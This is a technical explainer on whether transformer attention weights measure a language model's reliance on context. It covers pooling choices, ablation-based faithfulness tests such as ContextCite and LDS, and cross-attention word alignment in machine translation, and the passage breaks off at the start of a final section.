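# Attention weights as a measure of how much a language model relies on its context

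## What attention weights are and what it means to rely on context

Attention weights are numbers computed as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes text. Each weight is between 0 and 1 and gives the share of attention that one position in the text receives when the network updates another. Researchers often treat these weights as evidence of what an output depended on. For example, if a model answers a question about a long contract, the clauses that received the most attention look like the ones that produced the answer. Whether they did may vary by model, and checking requires a definition of dependence that is not based on attention.

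### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The context of a prediction is all the text the model can use to make it: the instructions, any documents in the prompt, the question, and the response so far.

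The network represents each position as a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises it through a stack of layers. Each layer runs an attention block, which moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

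### From queries and keys to weights

An attention block contains several heads, parallel units with their own learned matrices. At every position a head multiplies the current vector by three of these matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The formula for the weights comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. For a model that reads text from left to right it is:

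$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here i is the position that the head updates, j is a position it reads from, and d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product of query and key is a raw score for how well they match. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights of one head at one position sum to 1. Dividing by the square root of d_k keeps the scores from growing too large as d_k increases. If the entries of q and k were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_k, and without the scaling, the softmax's gradients would almost vanish for long vectors.

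Suppose an attention head reads from three positions with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth position that also scores 2 lowers the first position's weight from 0.67 to 0.40, although its score and content have not changed. A weight is a share of a fixed total, so it can fall simply because the text got longer.

Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to simplify the scores in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to two parts. One part compares the two positions. The other depends on position j alone, so a token for which it is large can draw weight from later positions whatever they contain. In GPT-2, at least, a high weight therefore need not mean that the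 two tokens are related. The second part comes from a bias term, a learned constant added to the query. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that newer families such as Llama leave such constants out.

### What the head does with its weights

Once the head has its weights, it multiplies each position's value vector by the weight for that position, adds up the results and passes the sum through an output matrix:

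$$\text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that an attention head performs two separate calculations. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. An attention weight reflects only the first calculation.

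The block then adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector already at position i. This addition is the residual connection. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a running sum, the "residual stream", which each layer adds to and later layers read from. The residual connection passes a position's own vector to the next layer in full, without an attention weight, so the weight a position gives itself measures only what it contributes through the head.

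Because each layer adds its output to a running total, the final logit of a predicted token is also a sum (leaving normalization steps aside): one term for each head in each layer, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token vector. The feed-forward terms contain no attention weights, though they can change the prediction as much as any head. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) divides the attention terms further, by the position each head read from. It also warns that after the first layer, the vector at a position is a mixture of several input tokens, so a high weight on the fifth position in a late layer is not a weight on the fifth token alone.

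### One softmax or several

Vaswani and colleagues built their transformer for translation, with two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the source, which is the sentence to be translated. Its heads use self-attention, in which every position can read from every other position in the same sequence. The decoder generates the translation and has two attention blocks per layer. The first, self-attention, covers the target prefix, which is the translation so far. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity so that their weights are exactly zero. The second, cross-attention, gives the decoder access to the source by taking queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder's output. Encoder-decoder speech recognition systems work the same way, but their source is a recording. In the recognizer that *Relaxed Attention* (2021) describes, the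 keys and values for cross-attention come from the encoder's last layer.

GPT-style models have only a decoder and no cross-attention. Instructions, documents, question and answer are all in one sequence, and each position attends to itself and everything before it. Translation research has also been moving toward decoder-only models, according to *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026).

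Attention weights mean different things in the two designs. In an encoder-decoder model, each cross-attention head's weights on the source sum to exactly 1 at every step, even when the next word follows from the target prefix alone, as with the second half of a fixed phrase. The weights can therefore show how a head distributed its attention within the source, but their total doesn't indicate how much the source mattered compared with the prefix. In a decoder-only model, each head applies one softmax to the whole context, so the share of attention on a supplied document can rise and fall. But that share also depends on the rest of the prompt, including the first token, which often receives a large share while contributing little (researchers call such a position an attention sink).

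A model with L layers of H heads produces L × H attention weights for every pair of positions, so 32 layers of 32 heads give 1,024 weights per pair. If that model is decoder-only and reads 1,000 tokens, it has 500,500 pairs, counting each position with itself, and about 512 million weights. People usually want to know something much narrower, such as whether the third paragraph mattered for the second sentence of the answer. Using attention weights to answer that requires pooling, which means combining the weights across heads, layers and tokens into a single number, called an attribution score, that stands for the influence of one piece of context.

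### Reliance as the effect of removal

Most of the recent literature defines influence through intervention. A model relied on a piece of context if removing it would substantially change the model's output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives this definition, which makes it possible to check attention-based scores against the effect of removing context.

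Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this idea into a test procedure. They cut the context C into d pieces, usually sentences, and hold fixed the query Q and the model's original response R. They then ablate the context by deleting some of the pieces, and compute how probable R would have been without them. An attribution method must score each piece in advance, and the researchers grade those scores in two ways.

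The first grade is the top-k drop. Delete the k pieces with the highest scores and measure the fall in the log-probability of the response:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without its top } k \text{ pieces}, Q)$$

With natural logarithms, a drop of 2.3 means the response became one-tenth as probable. If the pieces one method ranks highest cause a larger drop than those another ranks highest, the first method has found pieces that matter more.

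The top-k drop is silent about everything below the top k. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, covers the whole list. Draw m random ablations, each a vector v with a 1 for every piece that stays and a 0 for every piece that goes. For each one, record the actual probability f(v) of the response. The predicted effect is the sum of the scores τ of the pieces that stay, and the LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the two series:

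$$\hat f(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tau_i v_i, \qquad \text{LDS} = \rho\left(\{f(v^{(1)}),\dots,f(v^{(m)})\},\ \{\hat f(v^{(1)}),\dots,\hat f(v^{(m)})\}\right)$$

If three sentences score 5, 1 and 0, an ablation that keeps the first and third should leave the response more probable than one that keeps the second and third. An LDS of 1 means the scores put every ablation in the right order, and 0 means they don't help predict the order. Because only ranks count, multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change the LDS. This is convenient for attention weights, which are shares rather than probabilities of anything.

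Both measures rely on removing text, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues list several weaknesses of this approach in the ContextCite paper. When many sentences carry the same information, deleting one has no effect unless the others are deleted too, which a sum of separate scores cannot express. A deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. For example, without the sentence that introduces Charlie, "he" in the next sentence refers to John. And a response can depend on the context through its own earlier words. If the model has just written that someone was born in 1990, its next statement that he is 34 may seem to depend on no document, because the birth year is already in the response. Results may also vary with the method of removal, since ContextCite deletes the tokens, whereas *Learning to Attribute with Attention* leaves them in place and blocks attention to them in every head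 and layer.

It is also harder to tell how much a model relies on a passage when it has already learned the passage's content in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then asked questions with six passages attached, three from those documents and three from documents the models had not seen in fine-tuning. Four attribution methods scored the passages for each model before and after fine-tuning. The agreement between the two rankings ranged from only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Three of the methods generally gave lower scores after fine-tuning. The scores from the fourth, which uses the model's internal vectors instead of its output probabilities, changed only slightly. When the researchers used the scores to guess which passages the model had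 already learned, the best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Trinh and colleagues treat the unstable rankings as a flaw in the methods. But if reliance means the effect of removal, some instability is correct, because removing a passage changes the output less once the fact it states is in the model's parameters. The experiment does show that a low score is ambiguous, since the passage may be irrelevant, or relevant but redundant with memory. Top-k drop and LDS cannot detect this ambiguity because they work by removal too. As Trinh and colleagues observe, they also favour methods that work the same way. Deleting pieces one at a time is by definition the best possible strategy for the top-1 drop, and ContextCite fits its scores to random ablations much like the ones that LDS uses.

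### Influence is not support

A passage can support a statement without having influenced it, or influence it without supporting it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave these two relations their current names in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution means finding texts that support an output, as a citation does, while contributive attribution means finding texts that caused it. They drew the distinction because researchers working on citations and those tracing outputs to training data were using the word "attribution" for unrelated things. ContextCite applied the distinction to documents in the prompt.

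The difference between support and influence matters in practice. Suppose a model misreads a sentence in a report and states something false. A search for support would find nothing in the report, but a measure of influence should identify the misread sentence. Conversely, if the model answers correctly from memory while the right passage is in its context, the passage supports the answer but has almost no influence on it.

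Knowing whether an answer came from the context or from memory doesn't show whether it is true. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal vectors to tell the two sources apart, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of up to 0.96. Mismatches in attribution raised the risk of error by 30 to 70%, but correct attribution did not guarantee a correct answer.

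Attention weights can measure only influence, if they measure either relation. They describe a computation inside the model, and their formula has no step that checks a statement against a text.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A picture of attention over a sentence is often plausible. Vaswani and colleagues observed that many heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences, and suggested that attention might make models more interpretable. Such impressions are weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

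A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

They also reject tests against human labels of which words ought to matter, since a model may get its answer some other way. This rules out a common kind of comparison as a test of faithfulness. In the 2023 study, for example, Ferrando and colleagues graded explanations of GPT-2 and similar models by whether they gave a high rank to the word that grammar makes decisive, such as the noun that determines whether the verb should be "has" or "have". Scores from deleting words one at a time matched the grammar less well than scores calculated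 from the model's internal vectors. If reliance is defined by what happens when a word is removed, this result need not count against deletion. The models may depend on the grammatical cue less than a linguist would expect, or deleting a single word may be a crude test because it leaves a broken sentence. We can't tell which explanation is right by measuring agreement with grammar.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging the faithfulness of explanations by degree rather than as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They ask for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use. That is the sensible question to ask about attention, and top-k drop and LDS measure how faithful it is.

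### Why anyone would use attention instead

If reliance is defined by the effect of removing context, the direct way to measure it is to remove parts of the context and see how the output changes. This can take a lot of compute. Testing each sentence of a 98-sentence document separately takes 98 runs of the model. ContextCite uses only 32 runs, each with a random set of sentences removed, because a given statement usually depends on only a few sentences. Even so, the attribution takes 32 times as much compute as the response. The runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the response, but a new response requires new runs.

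Gradients are a shortcut for estimating the effect of removing each token. They measure how sharply the output would change under a tiny change to a token's vector, and a single backward pass through the network computes them for all tokens at once. That pass needs considerable extra computation and memory, and sensitivity to tiny changes only approximates the effect of removal.

A model computes attention weights as it produces its answer, so using them requires no repeated runs or backward pass. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) attributes their efficiency to this reuse, but cautions that raw attention is not always faithful to the model's decisions. But fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full table of weights, so a program has to recompute the relevant entries from the model's internal vectors.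 Even with this recomputation included, an attention-based method that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry timed on Llama-3.1-8B ran more than twice as fast as one forward pass and eight times as fast as one backward pass.

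## Combining every head and layer into one score

The usual way to turn attention weights into an attribution score is to average them over every head and layer. For a passage s and a response of n tokens, from a model with L layers of H heads, the score is:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j \in s} a^{(\ell,h)}_{t,j}$$

Here a is the weight that head h in layer ℓ gives to position j when the model predicts the t-th token of the response. Read from right to left, the formula adds up the weights on the passage's tokens, averages the result over the response, and then averages over heads and layers. Each of these steps has alternatives in use. Some programs also renormalise the weights so that they sum to 1 over the context of interest.

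Off-by-one errors are easy to make when matching attention weights to tokens. A decoder-only model predicts each token from the vector at the previous position, so the weights used to predict the third token of an answer are those at the second token.

The formula also ignores most of the weights. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 20, it uses at most 20,000 of about 520,000 pairs of positions, or 4%. The other pairs are mostly between two prompt tokens. If a head copies a date from a document into a position in the question, and the model then copies it from there into the answer, the score counts attention to the question and not to the document.

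### Recomputing the weights

If a model runs on FlashAttention, a program has to recompute the attention weights before it can pool them. FlashAttention works through the sequence in blocks and discards each block's weights after use to save memory. At 10,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes about 51 billion weights, which would fill roughly 100 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Attribution needs far fewer weights, about a billion (2 gigabytes) for a 100-token response to a prompt of that length. Even to score a single sentence, the program has to compute the softmax over every available position, because each weight is a share of the total. But it can add up the weights one layer at a time, so it never has to hold them all in memory at once.

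### Choosing heads and layers

Averaging attention weights over every head and layer is a convention with roots in translation research. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, calls it the typical approach for transformers and cites two translation studies that used it, by Kim, Tran and Ney (2019) and by Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023).

Averaging over heads and layers is also the default in Inseq, a Python library that computes attribution scores for models that generate text. Its documentation gives the example of a small translation model with six layers of eight heads, which reads 12 source tokens and produces 16 output tokens. Inseq averages the resulting 9,216 attention weights into a table of 192 numbers, one for each pair of source and output tokens.

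Inseq's default used to be different: the version that introduced attention scores averaged only the final layer's heads, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, a copy of the library's release notes. The same call on the same model could produce different scores depending on the version installed, so a paper that reports "attention scores from Inseq" needs to give the version or the pooling rule. Since version 0.5.0, the library has extracted the weights first and pooled them in a separate step, which makes it easier to try several rules on one set of weights.

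Some heads are probably more informative than others about what the output depended on, but an average over all heads counts them all equally. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The model listed all three of his field goals, at 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on those numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put high weights on apparently unrelated text.

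Averaging can hide the contribution of a single head like the one in layer 19. Suppose one head of 1,024 gives a token a weight of 0.8 and each of the others gives it 0.001. The token's average weight is about 0.0018, so it would rank below a token that gets 0.002 from every head.

A score that uses only the final layer can miss context that the model used in earlier layers. If a head in layer 19 has already copied the number 21 into the position that predicts the answer, the residual connection carries it forward and no later head has to attend to it again.

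Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, describes a version that uses a single later layer, layer 40 of the open model Qwen2.5-32B, and averages over its heads. Its example is a transcript that mentions several wounds, including one on the forehead. Comparing each chunk's meaning with the answer missed the forehead wound, because the word "forehead" was in an earlier chunk. Attention in a late layer can in principle capture this connection, since the vector at each position already contains information from earlier text. But knowing which layer works in one model is little help in choosing one for another.

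One can learn a coefficient for each head from ablations instead of choosing by hand. Experiments on speech models have compared single heads with pooled scores. Later sections cover both.

### Average, sum or maximum

For a fixed set of heads, averaging and summing give the same ranking, because the sum is the average times the number of heads. The two can give different rankings when comparing models with different numbers of heads, since a model with twice as many heads has twice the sum for the same average.

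Taking the maximum instead assumes that one strongly focused head is enough to show influence. The token with a weight of 0.8 in the example above would then get a high score. But the maximum ignores agreement between heads, so a token that gets 0.8 from one head scores the same as one that gets 0.8 from a hundred. A single head that follows a fixed pattern, such as always attending to the previous token, can also give a token a high score whatever its content. The results no longer sum to 1 over the positions, so they can't be read as shares.

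With a maximum, the order of operations also matters. The release notes on Ecosyste.ms include an example that picks four head numbers, averages each of them across the first few layers, and then takes the maximum of the four averages. Head numbering is arbitrary, so head 2 in one layer has no special connection to head 2 in the next. If two heads in different layers both focus on a token, this procedure gives a higher score when they happen to share a number. A plain average over heads and layers doesn't have this problem because it is the same in any order.

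### Adding up the tokens of a passage

People usually want scores for words, sentences or documents, but a model assigns attention weights to tokens. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, call aggregation a fundamental but often overlooked step. In their example, a model may process the word "Explanation" as "Expl" and "anation". A program first has to merge the scores of the two pieces into a word score, and can then merge word scores into sentence scores.

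Summing the attention weights on a passage's tokens favours long passages. If each token in a 200-token passage gets a weight of 0.001 and each token in a 10-token sentence gets 0.01, the sums are 0.2 and 0.1. The long passage scores twice as high as the sentence, even though its average weight per token is a tenth of the sentence's.

There is a good argument for summing the weights over a passage's tokens. If reliance means the effect of removal, a passage's score should include all its tokens, because deleting the passage removes them all at once. With sums, if we cut a passage in half, the scores of the halves also add up to the score of the whole, which is how the linear datamodeling score (LDS) treats them. Some experimental evidence supports the sum too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned head coefficients from ablating single tokens, and these coefficients also worked well for whole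 sentences when the weights were summed over each sentence.

Softmax gives every token the head can read a weight above zero, so a long passage accumulates some weight from each of its tokens even if it has no bearing on the answer. If a head spread its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, any 200-token passage would score 0.2. Dividing each passage's score by its length corrects for this, because it is equivalent to comparing the score with what the passage would get under an even spread. But it also lowers the score of a long document that contains one decisive sentence among many irrelevant ones. Scoring pieces of similar length, such as sentences, reduces both problems.

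### Averaging over the response

Averaging over the generated tokens treats them all as equally important. In "The shortest field goal was 21 yards", most words follow from the question and from grammar, and the model needs the context only for "21". In a ten-token response, a sentence in the context might get a weight of 0.5 at the token "21" and 0.02 at the other nine, for an average of 0.068. Another sentence with a weight of 0.08 at every token would rank above it, even if the model took the number from the first sentence.

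The obvious remedy is to score a shorter part of the response. In the ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues split each response into sentences and scored the context separately for each one. They also summed over the generated tokens instead of averaging. This doesn't change the ranking for a given sentence, but it does affect comparisons between sentences, since the longer one will have larger sums.

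### Renormalising can reverse the ranking

Many heads put much of their attention on the first token, and it is tempting to remove that token and rescale the rest. How a program does this can decide which part of the context comes out on top. Consider an invented case in which four heads attend to a first token S and two context tokens, A and B:

| Head | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
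| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The plain mean for A is (0.05 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.2625, and for B it is 0.2375, so A leads. Dropping S and rescaling each head's two remaining weights to sum to 1 gives A and B weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in head 1, 0.89 and 0.11 in head 2, 0.33 and 0.67 in head 3, and 0.14 and 0.86 in head 4. The mean is now about 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B, so B leads, although the model and its weights are the same.

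Inseq offers the mean, sum, maximum, minimum and product among its pooling functions. They don't agree on this example either:

| Pooling rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2625 | 0.2375 | A |
| Sum | 1.05 | 0.95 | A |
| Mean, then drop S and rescale | 0.525 | 0.475 | A |
| Drop S and rescale within each head, then mean | 0.47 | 0.53 | B |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.05 | tie |
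| Product | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | B |

A leads only because of head 2, since heads 3 and 4 give B more weight and head 1 weights the two tokens equally. Rescaling within heads changes the result because it multiplies head 3's weights by 3.3 and head 2's by only 1.1. The plain mean discounts a head that puts most of its attention on S, which is appropriate if such a head contributes little from the context, whereas rescaling treats attention to S as noise and counts each head the same. Rescaling can also magnify trivial differences. If head 1's weights on A and B were 0.06 and 0.04, rescaling would turn them into 0.6 and 0.4.

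Rescaling after the average is safer for ranking, because it divides every score by the same number. But it hides how much attention the context received in total. A context that got 2% of the attention and one that got 60% both end up with scores that sum to 1. Researchers sometimes need that total, for example to look for answers that ignore the supplied documents.

In encoder-decoder models, rescaling can produce a meaningless number. Inseq takes source scores from cross-attention and target-prefix scores from the decoder's self-attention. It doesn't use the encoder's self-attention for either. Each set of scores already sums to 1, so combining and rescaling them would assign exactly half of the total to the source and half to the prefix for every translated word.

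With many heads and one clearly dominant passage, most of these rules would probably rank the same passage first. The choice of rule matters more when several passages have similar scores, or when a few heads differ sharply from the rest. The weights don't show which rule is right, and finding out whether the model relied more on A or B requires removing each in turn.

### How well the plain average works

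Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale for ContextCite. They compared average attention with their own method on the instruction-tuned versions of two open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. For each model, they drew up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA contains questions about a whole Wikipedia article, HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one document, and CNN DailyMail contains news stories to summarize. The contexts averaged about 166, 42 and 32 sentences respectively. The researchers measured the LDS and the top-k drop after deleting the one, three and five highest-scoring sentences.

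Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. The pooling rule and the datasets were the same for both models, so a good result on one model is not a reason to trust the method on another. Even with only 32 ablations per response, ContextCite matched or beat average attention and the other baselines on both models. Average attention was still the best attention-based method tested, ahead of attention rollout, a more elaborate technique that multiplies the weights of successive layers.

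The ContextCite paper does not explain why the two models differ, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* narrows the possible explanations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini, the successor to Phi-3-mini, on four datasets with 400 examples each, and average attention again did poorly. For the football question, it gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. But when they replaced the equal weighting of heads with learned coefficients and kept the rest of the formula, the scores became about as accurate as those from many ablations. In that model, at least, the heads' attention weights contained usable information about reliance, which averaging them equally had obscured.

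## Cross-attention in translation: word alignment and reliance on the source

Attention was first used in machine translation, where researchers also began reading its weights as an explanation. Unlike question answering, translation has sentence pairs in which people have marked by hand which words correspond. Researchers have compared attention weights with those marks for years. The comparison is a poor test of reliance on the source, but it led to a plausible account of why many of the weights look wrong.

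### Soft alignment

Statistical translation systems learned from word alignments, which are lists of links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. A link either exists or it doesn't. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, replaced such links with weights. Their model was a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time (the transformer came three years later). Earlier networks of this kind had squeezed the whole source into a single vector, and they translated long sentences badly. Bahdanau and colleagues kept a vector h for every source word and gave the decoder a weighted sum of them for each word i of the translation:

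$$c_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

They described the weight α as the probability that target word i is aligned to, or translated from, source word j. This reading of the weights is called soft alignment. The new model also translated English to French much better than a single-vector model with the same training. It scored 26.75 against 17.82 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

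Reading the weights as word alignments was attractive because they looked plausible. When the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses the word order, the highest weights ran backwards through the English phrase. When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", the weights for "l'" covered both English words. Bahdanau and colleagues counted this as an advantage over hard alignment, since the form of the French article depends on the noun. The example also shows that a weight can depart from alignment for a good reason, because "man" helps determine the article even though "l'" is not its translation.

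Three years later, Koehn and Knowles (2017) reported departures that looked more serious. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, they checked how often the source word with the highest attention was the one that fast-align, a statistical alignment program, linked to the output word. The two matched for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five translation directions, but for only 14.9% from German to English. In their German example, every link seemed to be off by one position. Errors by fast-align can't explain this, because agreement was 77.2% from English to German. The German-English system translated well, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. They noted that each source vector in such a network contains information about the whole sentence, so the vector next to a word may contain enough information about that word to translate it.

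They also expected attention to do more than alignment. To translate a verb, a model may need the subject and object to determine the verb's meaning. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) describes a 2017 study by Ghader and Monz that is consistent with this. Attention that matched the alignment tended to accompany accurate prediction for nouns, but less so for verbs, even though the model translated verbs more accurately than nouns on average.

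### Alignment error rate

The standard measure of fit is the alignment error rate, or AER. Annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. If S is the set of sure links, P the set of all acceptable links (sure ones included) and A the set that a method proposes, then:

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose the annotators marked four sure links and two possible ones, and a method proposes five links, of which three are sure, one is possible and one is wrong. Its AER is 1 − (3 + 4) / (5 + 4), or 22%. AER doesn't penalize a method for proposing a possible link or for leaving one out.

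Most studies extract word alignments from a transformer by averaging the cross-attention heads of one layer and linking each target word to the source word with the highest weight. They also feed the decoder the human translation instead of its own output, a procedure called forced decoding, because the annotators aligned the source with that translation.

### Before or after the word is known

At each step, the decoder takes in the latest word of the translation and predicts the next one. When it translates "Ihren Bericht" as "his report", for example, it takes in "his" and predicts "report" in the same step. A researcher can read the cross-attention at that step as the alignment of either "report" or "his".

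*Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of assigning attention weights to words. From German to English, assigning the weights to the predicted word gave an error rate of 33.3%, and assigning them to the input word gave 20.9%, with a suitable layer chosen in each case. Merging the second set of links with links from a model trained in the opposite direction reduced the error to 17.9%, about the same as the 17.8% of GIZA++, a statistical program that had long been the standard.

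The gap arises because a decoder computes its attention before it selects a word, and the word is known only one step later. If either of two words could come next and they translate different parts of the source, the weights are the same whichever word the decoder selects, so they can't be the right alignment for both.

The choice of layer matters as much. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all layers, the error rate rose to 40.9% for predicted words and 54.7% for input words. Early layers mostly still represent the input word, while later layers represent the word being predicted, so the average probably mixes the alignments of two neighbouring words. Inseq averages over layers by default, which is a bad choice for alignment.

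For word alignment, the best attention weights to use are those from the step at which the target word is the decoder's input. They don't measure how much the model relied on the source to produce that word, however low their alignment error rate. The model computes them after it has produced the word, so they cannot have influenced it.

### What hand-made alignments penalise

Even for predicted words, a low alignment error rate (AER) is not evidence that attention reflects reliance. An annotator who sees "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen" translated as "ladies and gentlemen" would link "gentlemen" to "Kollegen". But a model that has already written "ladies and" hardly needs the source to continue. If it makes little use of "Kollegen" at that step and its attention correctly reflects this, the AER goes up, because hand-made alignments describe how two sentences correspond and cannot show that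 a word followed from the target prefix.

Chen and colleagues compare attention with a method that masks each source word in turn and links a target word to the source word whose masking changes its probability most. This is close to defining reliance as the effect of removal, so the method should do well if AER measured reliance. Its error rate from German to English was 38.1%, worse than the 33.3% for attention. Masking single words may be a crude test, since the model can often infer the missing word from the rest of the sentence. But it also seems likely that predictions often depend on source words other than the ones they translate. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human labels to test faithfulness applies fully here.

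### Attention to the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, examined where the misplaced attention goes. They trained a transformer with six layers of four heads on 1.9 million German-English sentence pairs from the European Parliament, and tested it on 508 pairs with hand-made alignments. Links to the source's final punctuation mark or to the special end-of-sentence token made up 60.6% of the errors for predicted words and 38.7% for input words. These links occurred with ordinary words, words that have no direct translation, and the last pieces of words that the tokenizer had split. The remaining errors were function words linked to the next content word, and links to other wrong words.

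Their explanation depends on the value vectors, which the attention weights scale. In their main model, the value vector of the end token was close to zero in every head. Suppose a content word has a value vector of length 10 and the end token has one of length 0.1. A head that gives the word a weight of 0.9 and the end token 0.1 produces an output of length about 9. With the weights swapped, the length is about 1. The residual connection then adds this small vector to the decoder's existing representation, and the prediction is almost the same as if the head had added nothing from the source.

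A head can't attend to nothing, because its weights must sum to 1. Attention to a nearly empty position has much the same effect. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained five models from different random starting points, and each developed such a position, though not always the same one. In one of the five the final punctuation mark took the role instead of the end token. (The next section covers positions of this kind, attention sinks, in general.)

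To check whether the prefix took over at these steps, they needed a measure of influence that did not come from attention. They added a little random noise to the source vectors, ran the model N times, and took the variance of the probability of the word in question:

$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^{(n)}) - \bar p\Big)^2$$

Here x̂ is the noisy source, y with the subscript "<t" is the prefix, and p̄ is the average probability over the N runs. The standard deviation of the noise was 1% of each vector's length. Adding noise to the prefix instead gives the prefix's score, and gradients show which words in the prefix mattered most.

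They worked through one sentence in detail. In its English version, a speaker greets the "ladies and gentlemen" of the parliament and would "like to begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report". The prefix contributed heavily to "gentlemen", for which "ladies" was an important word, and to "by", which depended most on "begin". Similarly, "thanking" strongly influenced "for". At all these steps the model put a lot of attention on the final tokens. By contrast, the first of the three tokens in "Burtone" came almost entirely from the source, while the later ones also depended on the tokens before them.

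If attention to the final tokens means "skip the source", those weights should be ignored when extracting an alignment. Ferrando and Costa-jussà set them to zero and took the highest remaining weight. They also tried replacing the plain average over heads with one that gives more weight to heads with larger gradients. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Predicted word | Input word |
|---|---|---|
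| Plain attention | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weighting the heads | 47.6 | 27.1 |
| Masking the final tokens | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Both | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement for predicted words came from masking, so even when most of the attention is on a final token, the right word often gets the largest share of the rest. But the error rate of 38.5% is still high, and above the 33.3% that Chen and colleagues got on the same language pair from predicted-word attention without masking. Implementation details evidently change the error rate by more than the correction does.

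### Does attention switch the source off?

The full title of the paper adds that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". The evidence for that is uneven.

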